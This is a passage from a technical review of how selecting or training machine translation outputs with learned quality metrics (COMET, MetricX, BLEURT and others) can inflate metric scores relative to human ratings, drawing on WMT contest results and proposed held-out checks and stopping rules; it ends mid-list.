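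The separate scores make that conclusion doubtful. On all six test sets, the model trained on CometKiwi scored 0.6 to 2.0 points higher than the self-judging model on the larger CometKiwi, but 0.2 to 0.5 points lower on xCOMET. Its whole advantage therefore came from a metric closely related to its own reward. The xCOMET differences are small but consistent.

Learning what the task was may also account for much of the large improvement over the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B had no training in following instructions, and putting a single example translation in its prompt raised its average xCOMET score into English from 79.5 to 89.4, compared with 92.6 for the self-judging model.

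Two bilingual annotators rated 200 segments in each direction. They scored the self-judging model above the standard instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, by 85.7 to 82.9 into Chinese and 91.1 to 89.7 into English. They did not rate any of the models trained with a learned metric as the reward, so the SSR-Zero results can't show whether such training avoids over-optimisation. Reinforcement learning against learned metrics has become fairly common. Yang and colleagues mention other 2025 systems trained this way, including MT-R1-Zero, which used BLEU, CometKiwi and a mixture of the two as rewards.

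In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had NLLB models translate English into a low-resource language and back. The reward was the similarity between the original English and the reconstruction. With chrF++ as the similarity measure, translation into all six languages they tested improved. For Central Aymara, the smaller model's chrF++ score against human references rose from 24.4 to 28.1.

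When Attia and Fikri instead used BLEURT as the reward for Central Aymara, BLEURT rose quickly and the chrF++ score of the Aymara translations collapsed. Training included a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, but they updated that copy every 16 steps, so the penalty may have done little to limit gradual drift. BLEURT was comparing English with English, the language in which Yan and colleagues had found it stable, so a metric that is reliable in one training set-up may not be reliable in another. However, Attia and Fikri tried BLEURT with only one language and one model, and they don't describe the collapsed translations.

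### Repeated MBR for marking errors

*Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, the closest recent parallel to the Czech–Ukrainian loop, trains a model to mark errors in translations. In each round, the language model Qwen3-30B generates 256 possible annotations of each translation. MBR keeps the annotation that agrees best with the others, and the researchers train the model on it. The utility, SoftF1, is a fixed formula rather than a learned metric, and it measures how much two sets of marked errors overlap.

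The researchers ran three rounds with each of three training methods. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning, scored against human annotations from WMT's 2024 metrics task. SPA and acc*eq measure how well the model's error counts rank systems and segments.

| Rounds | SoftF1 (utility) | Systems (SPA) | Segments (acc*eq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.518 |
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.851 | 0.578 |
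| 2 | 0.939 | 0.862 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.857 | 0.530 |

Segment-level agreement was highest after one round and had lost most of its gain by the third, while SoftF1 rose and then levelled off. With the other two training methods, one of them DPO, segment-level agreement hardly changed between rounds. SPA peaked after the second round with all three methods. A utility can evidently diverge from other measures even when it isn't a neural network with hidden faults. However, this experiment, too, has no control to separate the effects of selection from those of training repeatedly on the model's own output.

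The researchers had no rule for when to stop. They set the limit at three rounds because of the computation required, then judged two rounds best from the test scores. Choosing the round on the test set makes that round's result look slightly better than it would on new data.

They attribute the poor third round to a loss of variety among the candidates. The variance of the estimated utility, a sign of how much the candidates differ, fell from 0.0239 for the original model to 0.0142 after one round of fine-tuning and 0.0017 after two. But a developer cannot use this variance to decide when to stop. With DPO, it was 0.0005 after one round, lower than after two rounds of fine-tuning, yet a second round of DPO still raised SPA from 0.843 to 0.860.

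## Whether a second metric can detect the drift

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by scoring the selected translations with a held-out metric, one that had played no part in the selection. If the utility metric rises and the held-out metric doesn't, something has probably gone wrong. This check is easy to run and needs no raters, and it provides the only evidence of harm in the Czech–Ukrainian rounds.

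A held-out metric with the same faults as the utility metric will miss the drift, because both scores will rise together. A lexical metric has different faults, but its score may fall even when the translations have improved, because a good paraphrase shares fewer words with the reference.

Earlier experiments show why a fall in a lexical metric is hard to interpret. In Tan and colleagues' translations into Icelandic, BLEU fell and the output often switched into the wrong language. BLEU also fell when Freitag and colleagues selected translations by BLEURT in 2021, but raters found fewer errors.

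### Two metrics with overlapping errors

The model of quality plus error can include a second metric. Let the utility metric's score be $M = Q + E$ and the held-out metric's score be $M' = Q + F$. The errors $E$ and $F$ are both independent of quality but have a correlation $\rho$ with each other. A developer keeps the best of $n$ candidates by $M$. Compared with a random candidate, the winner's held-out score is higher by

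$$\text{held-out gain} = e(n)\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_E\,\sigma_F}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}}$$

As before, $e(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The table gives the gains for 50 candidates when both errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Spread of quality | Correlation of the errors | Utility gain | Held-out gain | Quality gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
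| 1 | 0.6 | 3.18 | 2.54 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.51 | 1.71 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 3.18 | 0.64 | 1.59 |

If the two metrics' errors are independent, the held-out score rises by exactly as much as quality. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the held-out score rises by 2.54 while quality rises by 1.59, so the held-out metric overstates the gain by 60%. The utility metric is less accurate, overstating the gain by 100%.

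Halving the spread of quality among the candidates makes the check much less reliable. The gain on the held-out metric is then 3.4 times the gain in quality, because the candidates differ less in quality but the error the two metrics share is as large as before. If later rounds of training make the candidates more alike in quality, the check will be least reliable in those rounds, when over-optimisation is also most likely.

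The held-out score can even rise while quality falls. In an earlier example with the smaller spread, the utility metric rewarded something harmful, its errors correlated at −0.6 with quality, and selection lowered quality by 0.14. If the held-out metric has the same fault and the two metrics' errors again correlate at 0.6, the held-out score rises by 0.70.

A negative correlation between the errors roughly models a lexical second metric, since the utility metric may overrate free paraphrases that the lexical metric underrates. In the last row of the table, this correlation hides 60% of a real improvement. If the lexical metric's error were also twice as large, its score would fall by 0.32 even though quality still rose by 1.59.

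A developer choosing a held-out metric cannot infer $\rho$ from the correlation between the two metrics' scores. Pombal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT. Two metrics would produce that figure if their errors varied as much as quality does and correlated at 0.5, and the check would then overstate the gain by half. Two more accurate metrics with independent errors could also produce it, and the check would then be exact. The developer needs human ratings of the same translations to tell these cases apart.

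### Fourteen metrics scoring each other's choices

*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) reports the broadest test of how metrics rise together. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to translate test sets in 14 language pairs, from English–German to English–Igbo, and drew 128 candidates per segment by epsilon sampling. They selected translations using each of 14 general-purpose metrics as the utility, with MBR for reference-based metrics and reranking for QE metrics, then scored each set of selected translations with all 14.

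The table shows part of the resulting matrix, averaged over the language pairs. MetricX is an error penalty, so lower is better.

| Selected by | MetricX | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-22 | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 77.5 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 77.6 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 49.3 |
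| xCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 78.1 | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 1.57 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 51.9 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 78.7 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Translations always scored best on the metric used to select them. This is true by definition for a QE metric, since reranking picks the candidate with the highest QE score. For the other metrics it is an empirical finding, because selection used pseudo-references and evaluation used human references.

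Selecting by one metric also raised scores on closely related metrics. Selecting by MetricX-QE achieved 74% of the improvement in MetricX that selecting by MetricX itself achieved, compared with 19% for COMET-22 and only 4% for chrF. A developer who selects with MetricX-QE and checks with MetricX would therefore see a large improvement even if much of it was shared error.

The learned metrics gave conflicting results, though. Six of them (MetricX, two sizes of xCOMET and three versions of CometKiwi) scored MetricX-QE's selections higher than greedy output. COMET-22 and BLEURT scored the selections slightly lower, as did human raters. So whether the check detected the drift depended on which metric the developer used. But COMET-22 and BLEURT are not good checks on each other, because selecting by either one raised the other's score.

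One Chinese sentence in the test data shows how two metrics can make the same mistake. A customer has asked whether an order has shipped, and the source says that the seller replied "not yet" and can ship in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX and MBR with xCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. A rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy and gave the greedy translation none. When scored against the human reference, the wrong translation still did better than the greedy one on MetricX (0.26 against 0.66, where lower is better) and no worse on xCOMET-XXL. COMET-22 and the largest CometKiwi both scored it below the greedy translation. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that MetricX gives good scores to such errors partly because it does not use the source, so an invented detail that appears in many pseudo-references is scored as correct.

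### Where COMET and chrF part ways

Pombal and colleagues looked below the averages, at single sentences. For their main experiment they drew 20 candidates per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised in translation, and ran MBR with four metrics in turn. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Selected by | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
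| No metric (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

Selection by COMET-22 raised COMET-22 by 1.16 points, lowered chrF by 3.48 and lowered BLEURT by 0.34. CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX all improved.

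The fall in BLEURT disappeared when the researchers drew 50 candidates instead of 20, and also when they used the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower. In the other three directions they tested (English to German, German to English and Chinese to English), selection by COMET-22 raised BLEURT.

The evidence for a fall in chrF is much stronger, and chrF also fell by about 1 point in the other translation directions. But the kinds of translation that COMET-22 scores highly may not account for the whole fall. Selecting with chrF itself raised the English–Chinese chrF score only 0.22 above greedy decoding, so the typical sampled candidate must have had a lower chrF score than the greedy translation. Choosing from the samples with any metric that ignores shared characters would therefore lower chrF somewhat.

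To isolate the effect of selection on single sentences, the researchers compared two kinds of improvement. The first came from replacing Tower's 7-billion-parameter model with its 70-billion-parameter model, both with greedy decoding, so no metric chose the output. The second came from keeping the smaller model and replacing greedy decoding with COMET-22 selection. For each sentence, they recorded the changes in COMET-22 and chrF.

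With the larger model, COMET-22 and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. With COMET-22 selection, they agreed for about 63%, and for about 33% COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. Disagreement therefore increased only modestly, but nearly all of it was now in that direction. Sentences whose chrF score did not change gained almost 2 COMET-22 points on average.

A third of the sentences account for the gap between the averages, and a developer can list them with a short program. Reading a sample should show fairly quickly whether they are paraphrases or mistakes. Some disagreement is normal, so the developer also needs a comparison like the one with the larger model to know how much to expect.

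The shift also appeared when Pombal and colleagues replaced chrF with human scores, so harmless paraphrasing probably does not explain all of it. Selection by BLEURT distorted COMET-22's scores similarly but less strongly.

Language models trained as judges had the same problem. Prometheus 2 and InstructScore each gave higher scores to the Chinese–English translations they had selected, but COMET-22 and chrF scored those translations lower than greedy output.

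Using a metric to choose training data had milder effects. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 sentence pairs that a QE metric had picked from 10 million. On English–Chinese, data picked by CometKiwi improved all nine metrics compared with random data. On English–German, however, data picked by xCOMET raised the reference-free xCOMET score from 61.2 to 63.0 but lowered CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2 and chrF from 50.8 to 39.6. CometKiwi and xCOMET come from the same company, so even a related metric can detect a severe enough failure.

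### Predicting what COMET would normally have said

Pombal and colleagues then tried to correct the utility metric's score instead of replacing it. Their method, MintAdjust, needs no human ratings. It works in three steps:

1. Take translations that no metric selected, such as Tower's greedy output. Score each one with COMET-22 and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
2. Train a regression model to predict the COMET-22 score from the other four scores. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees.
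3. Score the selected translations with the four other metrics, and use the regression's prediction in place of the real COMET-22 score.

The prediction is the COMET-22 score that a translation with those four scores would usually get when nobody was optimising COMET-22. If COMET-22 overrates the selected translation and the other metrics don't, the prediction will be lower than the actual COMET-22 score. If the other metrics overrate it too, the prediction will still contain the error. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect the errors of several metrics to dilute one another.

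They tested the method on WMT's 2024 results in 11 language pairs. One entry, Tower-v2 with COMET-22 selection, had come first in every pair by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) for comparisons that include this entry. The strong systems are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Evaluated by | Against all systems | Against strong systems |
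|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (the utility) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MintAdjust's margin over COMET-22 is 0.0001 overall and 0.0071 among strong systems, which is too small to matter much in practice. No single held-out metric did better than COMET-22, and following the usual advice to switch to another metric would have made the ranking slightly worse.

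The results for separate languages suggest why. These are the SPA figures against the strong systems in four of the 11 pairs:

| Language pair | COMET-22 | MetricX | chrF | MintAdjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.019 | 0.996 |
| English–Russian | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.036 | 0.985 |
| English–Japanese | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.699 | 0.316 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.788 | 0.266 |

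A metric that called every comparison a tie would get at least 0.5. In each of these pairs, the figures for COMET-22 and chrF add up to about 1, as happens when two metrics rank translations in opposite orders with near certainty. The learned metrics appear to have ranked the COMET-selected translations above their competitors in all four pairs, and chrF to have ranked them below. The learned metrics were right about Czech and Russian, and chrF was right about Japanese and Chinese. Neither kind of metric distinguished the languages in which the selected translations were better from those in which they weren't. MintAdjust mostly agreed with COMET-22, and more than half of its average gain among strong systems came from Japanese–Chinese, where it was still badly wrong.

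The choice of metrics made more difference than the correction. Using only reference-based metrics as inputs raised MintAdjust's overall SPA to 0.851, while QE metrics alone gave 0.820 and lexical metrics alone 0.607. Simply averaging the reference-based metrics' rescaled segment scores gave 0.846. Since the researchers compared these combinations on the test data, the best one may do less well on other data.

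### Choosing a panel of held-out metrics

A panel of metrics can also overrate a system, as WMT25 shows, although it should be harder to exploit than a single metric. WMT25's AutoRank score averaged three trained metrics (MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi) and two prompted language models (GPT-4.1 and Command A). Kocmi and colleagues report that Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first by AutoRank in all but one language pair. It had the best human ratings of any machine system only for English–Korean. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning with a larger version of xCOMET and a prompted judge as rewards, so the panel included metrics similar to both rewards.

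In most pairs the system was still good, and for English–Chinese it scored within 0.2 points of the winner. The worst mismatch was in Egyptian Arabic. In the preliminary WMT25 ranking, Kocmi and colleagues list each panel member's score separately, which allows a comparison with the later human ratings:

| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX penalty | Command A judge | GPT-4.1 judge | Human score |
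|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | 5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | 7.8 | 78.4 | 84.1 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | 7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 | 60.6 |

All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above the other two systems. Both judges scored the other two higher, though by a much smaller margin than people did. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. The judges' prompt named the target language, whereas QE metrics usually don't receive that information. The disagreement within the panel was therefore a warning, but averaging the scores hid it. A developer should check each panel member's scores separately and read the output when different types of metric disagree.

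Pairing a trained metric with a judge adds more new information than pairing two trained metrics or two judges. Kocmi and colleagues ranked the systems' translations of each paragraph by each of the five scores and divided the rankings into tenths. For 24% of the translations, the best and worst placings were at least six tenths apart. Among the more divergent cases, one metric placed a translation lowest and the other placed it highest about 22,000 times for xCOMET and the Command A judge, but only about 10,000 times for the two judges.

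Metrics also differ in how much they reward *adequacy* (preserving the meaning of the source) and *fluency* (reading well in the target language). *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) points out that when one system is more adequate and another more fluent, a metric's ranking can match only one of the two criteria. If the utility favours fluency, a held-out metric with the same preference will give high scores to fluent mistakes. At least one metric in the panel should be sensitive to lost or invented meaning.

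Prompted language model judges now look like the most promising addition. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took about 200 English texts for each of two target languages, with eight WMT25 translations of each text. They compared the rankings from metrics and judges with human scores by Kendall's tau, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best QE metric reached 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian. The best judges, which compared translations in pairs, reached 23.1 and 30.8.

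A judge's verdict can depend on which translation comes first, so Wu and colleagues presented every pair of translations in both orders. The stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, gave inconsistent verdicts for 10 to 18% of pairs, and the weaker ones for up to about half. Ranking eight candidates this way takes 56 calls. Checking a new round against the previous one takes only two per segment, so it is feasible even for a large test set. These results cover only two language pairs, and the judges compared the output of different systems, not successive rounds of one model.

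A sensible panel for a loop that selects with COMET-22 would therefore include chrF, a reference-based metric from another family such as MetricX, and a prompted judge that works well in the target language. BLEURT is a weaker choice because its scores correlate strongly with COMET-22's. Automatic checks of length and language, like those He and colleagues used as a filter, would test for the worst failures with little compute. For languages with very little data, the panel may consist only of chrF or chrF++. The WMT25 organisers used chrF++ alone for Bhojpuri and Maasai because nobody had established that their other metrics worked for those languages.

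A metric stops being held out if it is also used as a reward, to choose checkpoints or to filter training data. Wu and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to select their final translations, so a high score from it would no longer be independent evidence of their quality. The WMT25 organisers included a judging prompt in AutoRank partly to reduce bias towards systems that select by a metric, but some teams had trained their systems on the same prompt.

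## What human raters say about metric-selected translations

Professional raters have compared metric-selected translations with a model's ordinary output in several studies, with conflicting results. In 2021, raters found significantly fewer errors in English–German translations selected with BLEURT than in beam search output. In 2024, raters found that none of eight learned metrics generally improved translations when used for selection, and in four cases the selected translations were significantly worse.

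Both studies concern one round of selection, so the ratings can't show how repeating it affects quality. The closest human evidence on repetition comes from the evaluation of ReST, in which the raters' ranking of the models differed from their ranking by reward.

### Fewer errors with BLEURT

In the 2021 study, Freitag and colleagues hired nine professional translators to mark errors using the MQM method, with the surrounding document in view. The translators rated beam search output, a human translation and the translations MBR selected with each of five utility metrics, two of them versions of BLEURT. All the MBR selections came from the same 1,000 samples per sentence.

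| Output | English–German: BLEU | MQM penalty | German–English: BLEU | MQM penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 34.3 | 2.030 | 33.1 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 34.7 | 1.855 | 33.3 | 0.323 |
| MBR with chrF | 34.2 | 2.139 | 32.5 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 34.2 | 2.445 | 32.6 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | 1.571 | 28.2 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | 1.661 | 28.4 | 0.272 |
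| Human translation | 31.5 | 0.388 | 29.5 | 0.447 |

The two BLEURT selections have the lowest BLEU scores in the table, but human raters gave them the lowest penalties of any machine output in both directions. Their improvements over beam search are statistically significant only for English to German. For German to English, beam search already had a lower penalty than the human translation, which contained critical errors, so there was less to improve.

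The gains went beyond style. For English to German, selection with the newer BLEURT reduced major errors of awkward style from 66 to 46. It also reduced major mistranslations from 70 to 58, omissions from 18 to 7, and terms that didn't suit the context from 151 to 98.

Selection lowered human scores in some other conditions of the same study. Three translators scored further English–German output from 0 (worst) to 6 (best). MBR with BLEURT raised the main model's average from 4.47 to 4.67, but lowered the average from 4.31 to 3.55 when a smaller model supplied the candidates. QE reranking of the main model's samples lowered its average to 4.05 with one COMET QE metric and 3.44 with another.

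*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) is another early study that favours selection. Pombal and colleagues cite it as evidence that people prefer translations selected with a metric, but also as a warning, because selection weakened the metrics' agreement with human rankings of systems. Both findings can be true, because selection can improve translations by less than the metric scores indicate. Raters also preferred MBR to beam search in the later comparison of sampling methods.

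### More accuracy errors with Gemini

Kovacs and colleagues ran a broader human evaluation in 2024, using the Gemini translations on which they had compared 14 metrics. They took 400 source segments for each of six language pairs: English to German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and Chinese to English. Raters used the MQM method to mark errors in greedy output, human references and translations selected in various ways. The same rater scored every version of a given segment, up to 15, so a harsh or lenient rater affected all versions alike.

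Human raters did not generally score translations selected with a single metric above greedy output. They scored them significantly lower when the metric was MetricX for Chinese–English, MetricX-QE or IndicCOMET (a version of COMET for Indian languages) for English–Malayalam, and AfriCOMET-QE for English–Swahili. Learned metrics such as MetricX and xCOMET-XXL had scored those translations significantly better than greedy output. Human raters did score translations selected with certain combinations of metrics above greedy output.

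For English–German and Chinese–English, the researchers also published the penalties by error type for seven sets of texts, such as news, user reviews and manuals. The table shows the unweighted average of the seven sets. "Other" covers style, terminology and local conventions such as date formats.

| Output | Accuracy | Fluency | Other | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.56 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
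| Selected with COMET-22 | 1.62 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 2.54 |
| Selected with MetricX-QE | 2.04 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 2.84 |
| Selected with MetricX | 1.91 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 2.96 |
| Selected with xCOMET-XXL | 2.09 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 3.09 |
| Selected with CometKiwi-XXL | 1.93 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 3.21 |
| Human reference | 1.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 2.69 |

Selecting translations with COMET-22 left the error total almost unchanged. Selecting with the other four metrics raised it by 10 to 25%, mostly through accuracy errors. These averages cover 35 comparisons with greedy decoding (five metrics on seven sets of texts). The selected translations were significantly worse in five comparisons and significantly better in none.

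Kovacs and colleagues conclude from their full results that selection generally improves fluency in languages with plenty of training data but reduces accuracy in most language pairs. In these averages, fluency improves by no more than 0.06 points, while the accuracy penalty rises by at least 0.35 points with every metric except COMET-22.

The online seller's message, in which "not yet" became "don't have it in stock yet", is an example of this. The mistranslated version was no more fluent than the greedy translation, since each lost one point for fluency. But the rater marked no errors in the versions selected with MetricX-QE and with CometKiwi-XXL, which were better than the greedy translation.

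The same example shows how noisy the ratings can be. One rater gave no penalty to a version that described the order as "not ready yet" but deducted 5 points for accuracy from another that had "not yet ready". With only one rater per translation, Kovacs and colleagues couldn't measure how often raters would disagree. They also tested only one translation model, and 400 segments may be too few to detect a small improvement. The significant declines are therefore firmer evidence than the many comparisons in which raters found no clear difference.

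### Why the studies disagree

Kovacs and colleagues suspect that better translation models are the main cause. If earlier gains came largely from fluency and style, a model that already writes fluently has less to gain, and the metric's errors can outweigh that smaller gain. In 2021 the human English–German translation had less than a fifth of the penalty of beam search output, so beam search had plenty of room to improve. In 2024 greedy output from Gemini had lower penalties than the human references in all six language pairs.

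This fits the simple model of quality plus error, in which selection helps less when the candidates are closer in quality. It also fits Tan and colleagues' ratings of Qwen2.5 output, in which reranking helped the 7-billion-parameter model much more than the 72-billion-parameter one, although their baseline was a single sample rather than greedy output.

Other results fit less well. Three of the four significant declines in 2024 were in Malayalam and Swahili, where Gemini presumably had more room to improve than in German. The metrics may be less reliable in those languages, which could cancel the advantage. In 2021, selection harmed the smaller model and helped the larger one. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's candidates, which were too poor to choose from or to use as pseudo-references. So the benefit may be greatest for models of middling quality, whose samples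 include good translations that ordinary decoding misses.

Fluency improved very little in the 2024 results, so a trade of accuracy for fluency only partly describes them. Such a trade is not inherent in selection, since mistranslations and omissions both fell in 2021. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell partly because metrics such as MetricX ignore the source. This can explain at most part of the loss, because MetricX-QE and CometKiwi-XXL both take the source as input and use no pseudo-references, yet their accuracy penalties were slightly higher than that of MetricX.

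The choice of metric matters. In 2021, selecting from the same samples with YiSi or chrF raised the English–German penalty, while selecting with BLEURT lowered it. The 2024 human evaluation did not include translations selected with BLEURT, the metric behind the clearest early success.

Kovacs and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by calculating Kendall's tau between each metric's scores and the ratings they had collected. When scored against pseudo-references, as in MBR, the English–German translations gave these values:

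| Metric | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| BLEURT | 0.134 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.134 |
| COMET-22 | 0.125 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.111 |
| MetricX | 0.089 |
| chrF | 0.049 |

For Chinese–English, BLEURT (0.271) was slightly below MetricX (0.289) and well below xCOMET-XL (0.336). The researchers conclude that a different single metric would probably not have given much better translations. That is reasonable, but the test is indirect because most of the rated translations had already been selected using some metric, and agreement on those may not match agreement across all 128 candidates.

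The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the metric. Freitag and colleagues compared selection with beam search and drew 1,000 unfiltered samples from a model trained only for translation. Kovacs and colleagues compared selection with greedy decoding and drew 128 filtered samples from a general language model. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time with the same raters, so the relative importance of the possible causes remains unknown.

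### Metric-optimised systems in the WMT contests

The WMT translation contest is a larger test, because the organisers rank many systems first by automatic metrics and then by human ratings. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Tower entry with COMET selection led every automatic ranking in 2024 but had more mixed results in the human ratings.

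Human raters gave Tower the highest average score of any machine system only for English–Czech. For English–Chinese it tied with GPT-4 at 89.6 out of 100, but GPT-4 ranked higher in the significance tests. Tower came between second and fourth in seven language pairs, fifth for English–Spanish and joint sixth for English–Japanese. Among the better-resourced languages, it trailed the best machine system by the most in Spanish, scoring 88.9 against 93.4.

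Tower was still a very good system. The organisers count it as a winner in eight of the 11 language pairs, because they group systems that the human ratings don't clearly separate and exclude human translations. The automatic ranking exaggerated Tower's lead over systems of similar quality and in some languages put it ahead of better ones.

In their summary, Kocmi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to using COMET for both selection and the automatic ranking. But the ranking averaged two other metrics, MetricX-23-XL and CometKiwi-XL, so the metrics that overrated Tower were related to COMET but were not COMET itself. Pombal and colleagues found that COMET-22 was biased too. On English–Chinese, for the same difference in human score, it tended to favour Tower more than it favoured GPT-4.

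These results don't show that COMET selection made Tower's translations worse, because the contest didn't include the same Tower model's output without selection for raters to score.

The 2025 contest came closer to such a comparison. Kocmi and colleagues included Command A, a language model with 111 billion parameters, and CommandA-WMT, a version its developers adapted for the contest. The adapted version used MBR, but its developers had also trained it further on preferences between translations. The table gives results for every language pair in which people rated both systems. A lower AutoRank is better, and a higher human score is better, including for the negative MQM scores for Korean.

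| Language pair | AutoRank: Command A | AutoRank: CommandA-WMT | Human: Command A | Human: CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Korean | 6.0 | 2.9 | −4.7 | −4.3 |
| English–Maasai | 7.9 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
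| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all eight pairs, and the human score improved in six. For the first three pairs listed, the human gains were large enough to separate the two systems in the official ranking. For Czech–German the adapted version ranked below the original, and for Egyptian Arabic its score fell by more than half. A likely reason for the Arabic drop is that it wrote Modern Standard Arabic, as many systems did, though the findings include no explanation for this particular system. Both the improvements and the declines could come from the extra training as well as from selection.

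Algharb, a fine-tuned Qwen 3 model with only 14 billion parameters, had the best result of any system using selection. Its developers used both MBR and QE. It came fourth in the automatic ranking for English–Chinese, but raters put it first, with 88.4 against 86.9 for Claude 4 and 83.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For English–Ukrainian it was statistically level with Gemini. The Chinese result needs some caution because two raters' scores for the same translations correlated at only 0.23 on average. Even so, a developer can evidently use metric-based selection and still satisfy human raters.

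In2x, by contrast, ranked lower with human raters than with AutoRank. This 72-billion-parameter system also used MBR, and AutoRank placed it second for both English–Japanese and Japanese–Chinese. Among the machine systems that people rated, it came twelfth for the first pair and joint tenth for the second. It combined MBR with further training and several models, so here too the effect of selection alone is unclear.

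Shy-hunyuan-MT used learned metrics as training rewards rather than for selection. It also ranked lower with human raters than on AutoRank, coming seventh among machine systems for English–Japanese. Among systems with openly released models of at most 20 billion parameters, it was still the best in 10 language pairs.

The human ranking for 2026 was still to come in August, when *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) listed that year's findings paper as forthcoming. The new contrastive rating method would suit comparing one model's output with and without selection, if someone enters both.

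## Stopping rules: what to watch, when to stop and which model to keep

Someone who repeats selection and training has to decide when to end each round and when to stop running new ones. Guttmann and colleagues trained within a round until COMET-22, the metric they were optimising, stopped improving. They used the other metrics to decide whether to run another round.

### The stop within a round and the stop between rounds

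Early stopping usually protects a model from memorising its training data. When it is based on COMET-22 scores, it also fits the model more closely to the metric, because among checkpoints of equal quality it keeps the one whose score most overstates its quality.

Guttmann and colleagues stopped training their original models after ten checks in a row without improvement in cross-entropy, which measures how much probability a model gives to the human translations in the validation data. A developer could also use cross-entropy or a held-out metric to decide when to stop training within the later rounds. The paper doesn't test whether that would slow the drift.

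The criterion for stopping between rounds, a decrease in metrics other than COMET-22, is imprecise. Read literally, it should have ended the Czech–Ukrainian experiment after round two, because BLEU had already fallen on both test sets, but the experiment continued to a third round. The paper's main tables list only chrF, COMET-22 and BLEURT, all of which had risen in round two. The BLEU scores are in the appendix.

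The English–German signal, a gain on medical text with a loss on general text, suits a developer who wants to preserve general ability. A hospital that translates only medical reports might reasonably accept the loss and continue.

### Writing the rule down

A usable version of the rule between rounds has to specify five things before the first round:

- Signal: the metric or human rating to watch.
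- Data: the sentences on which to measure it.
- Margin: how far the signal must fall before the fall counts.
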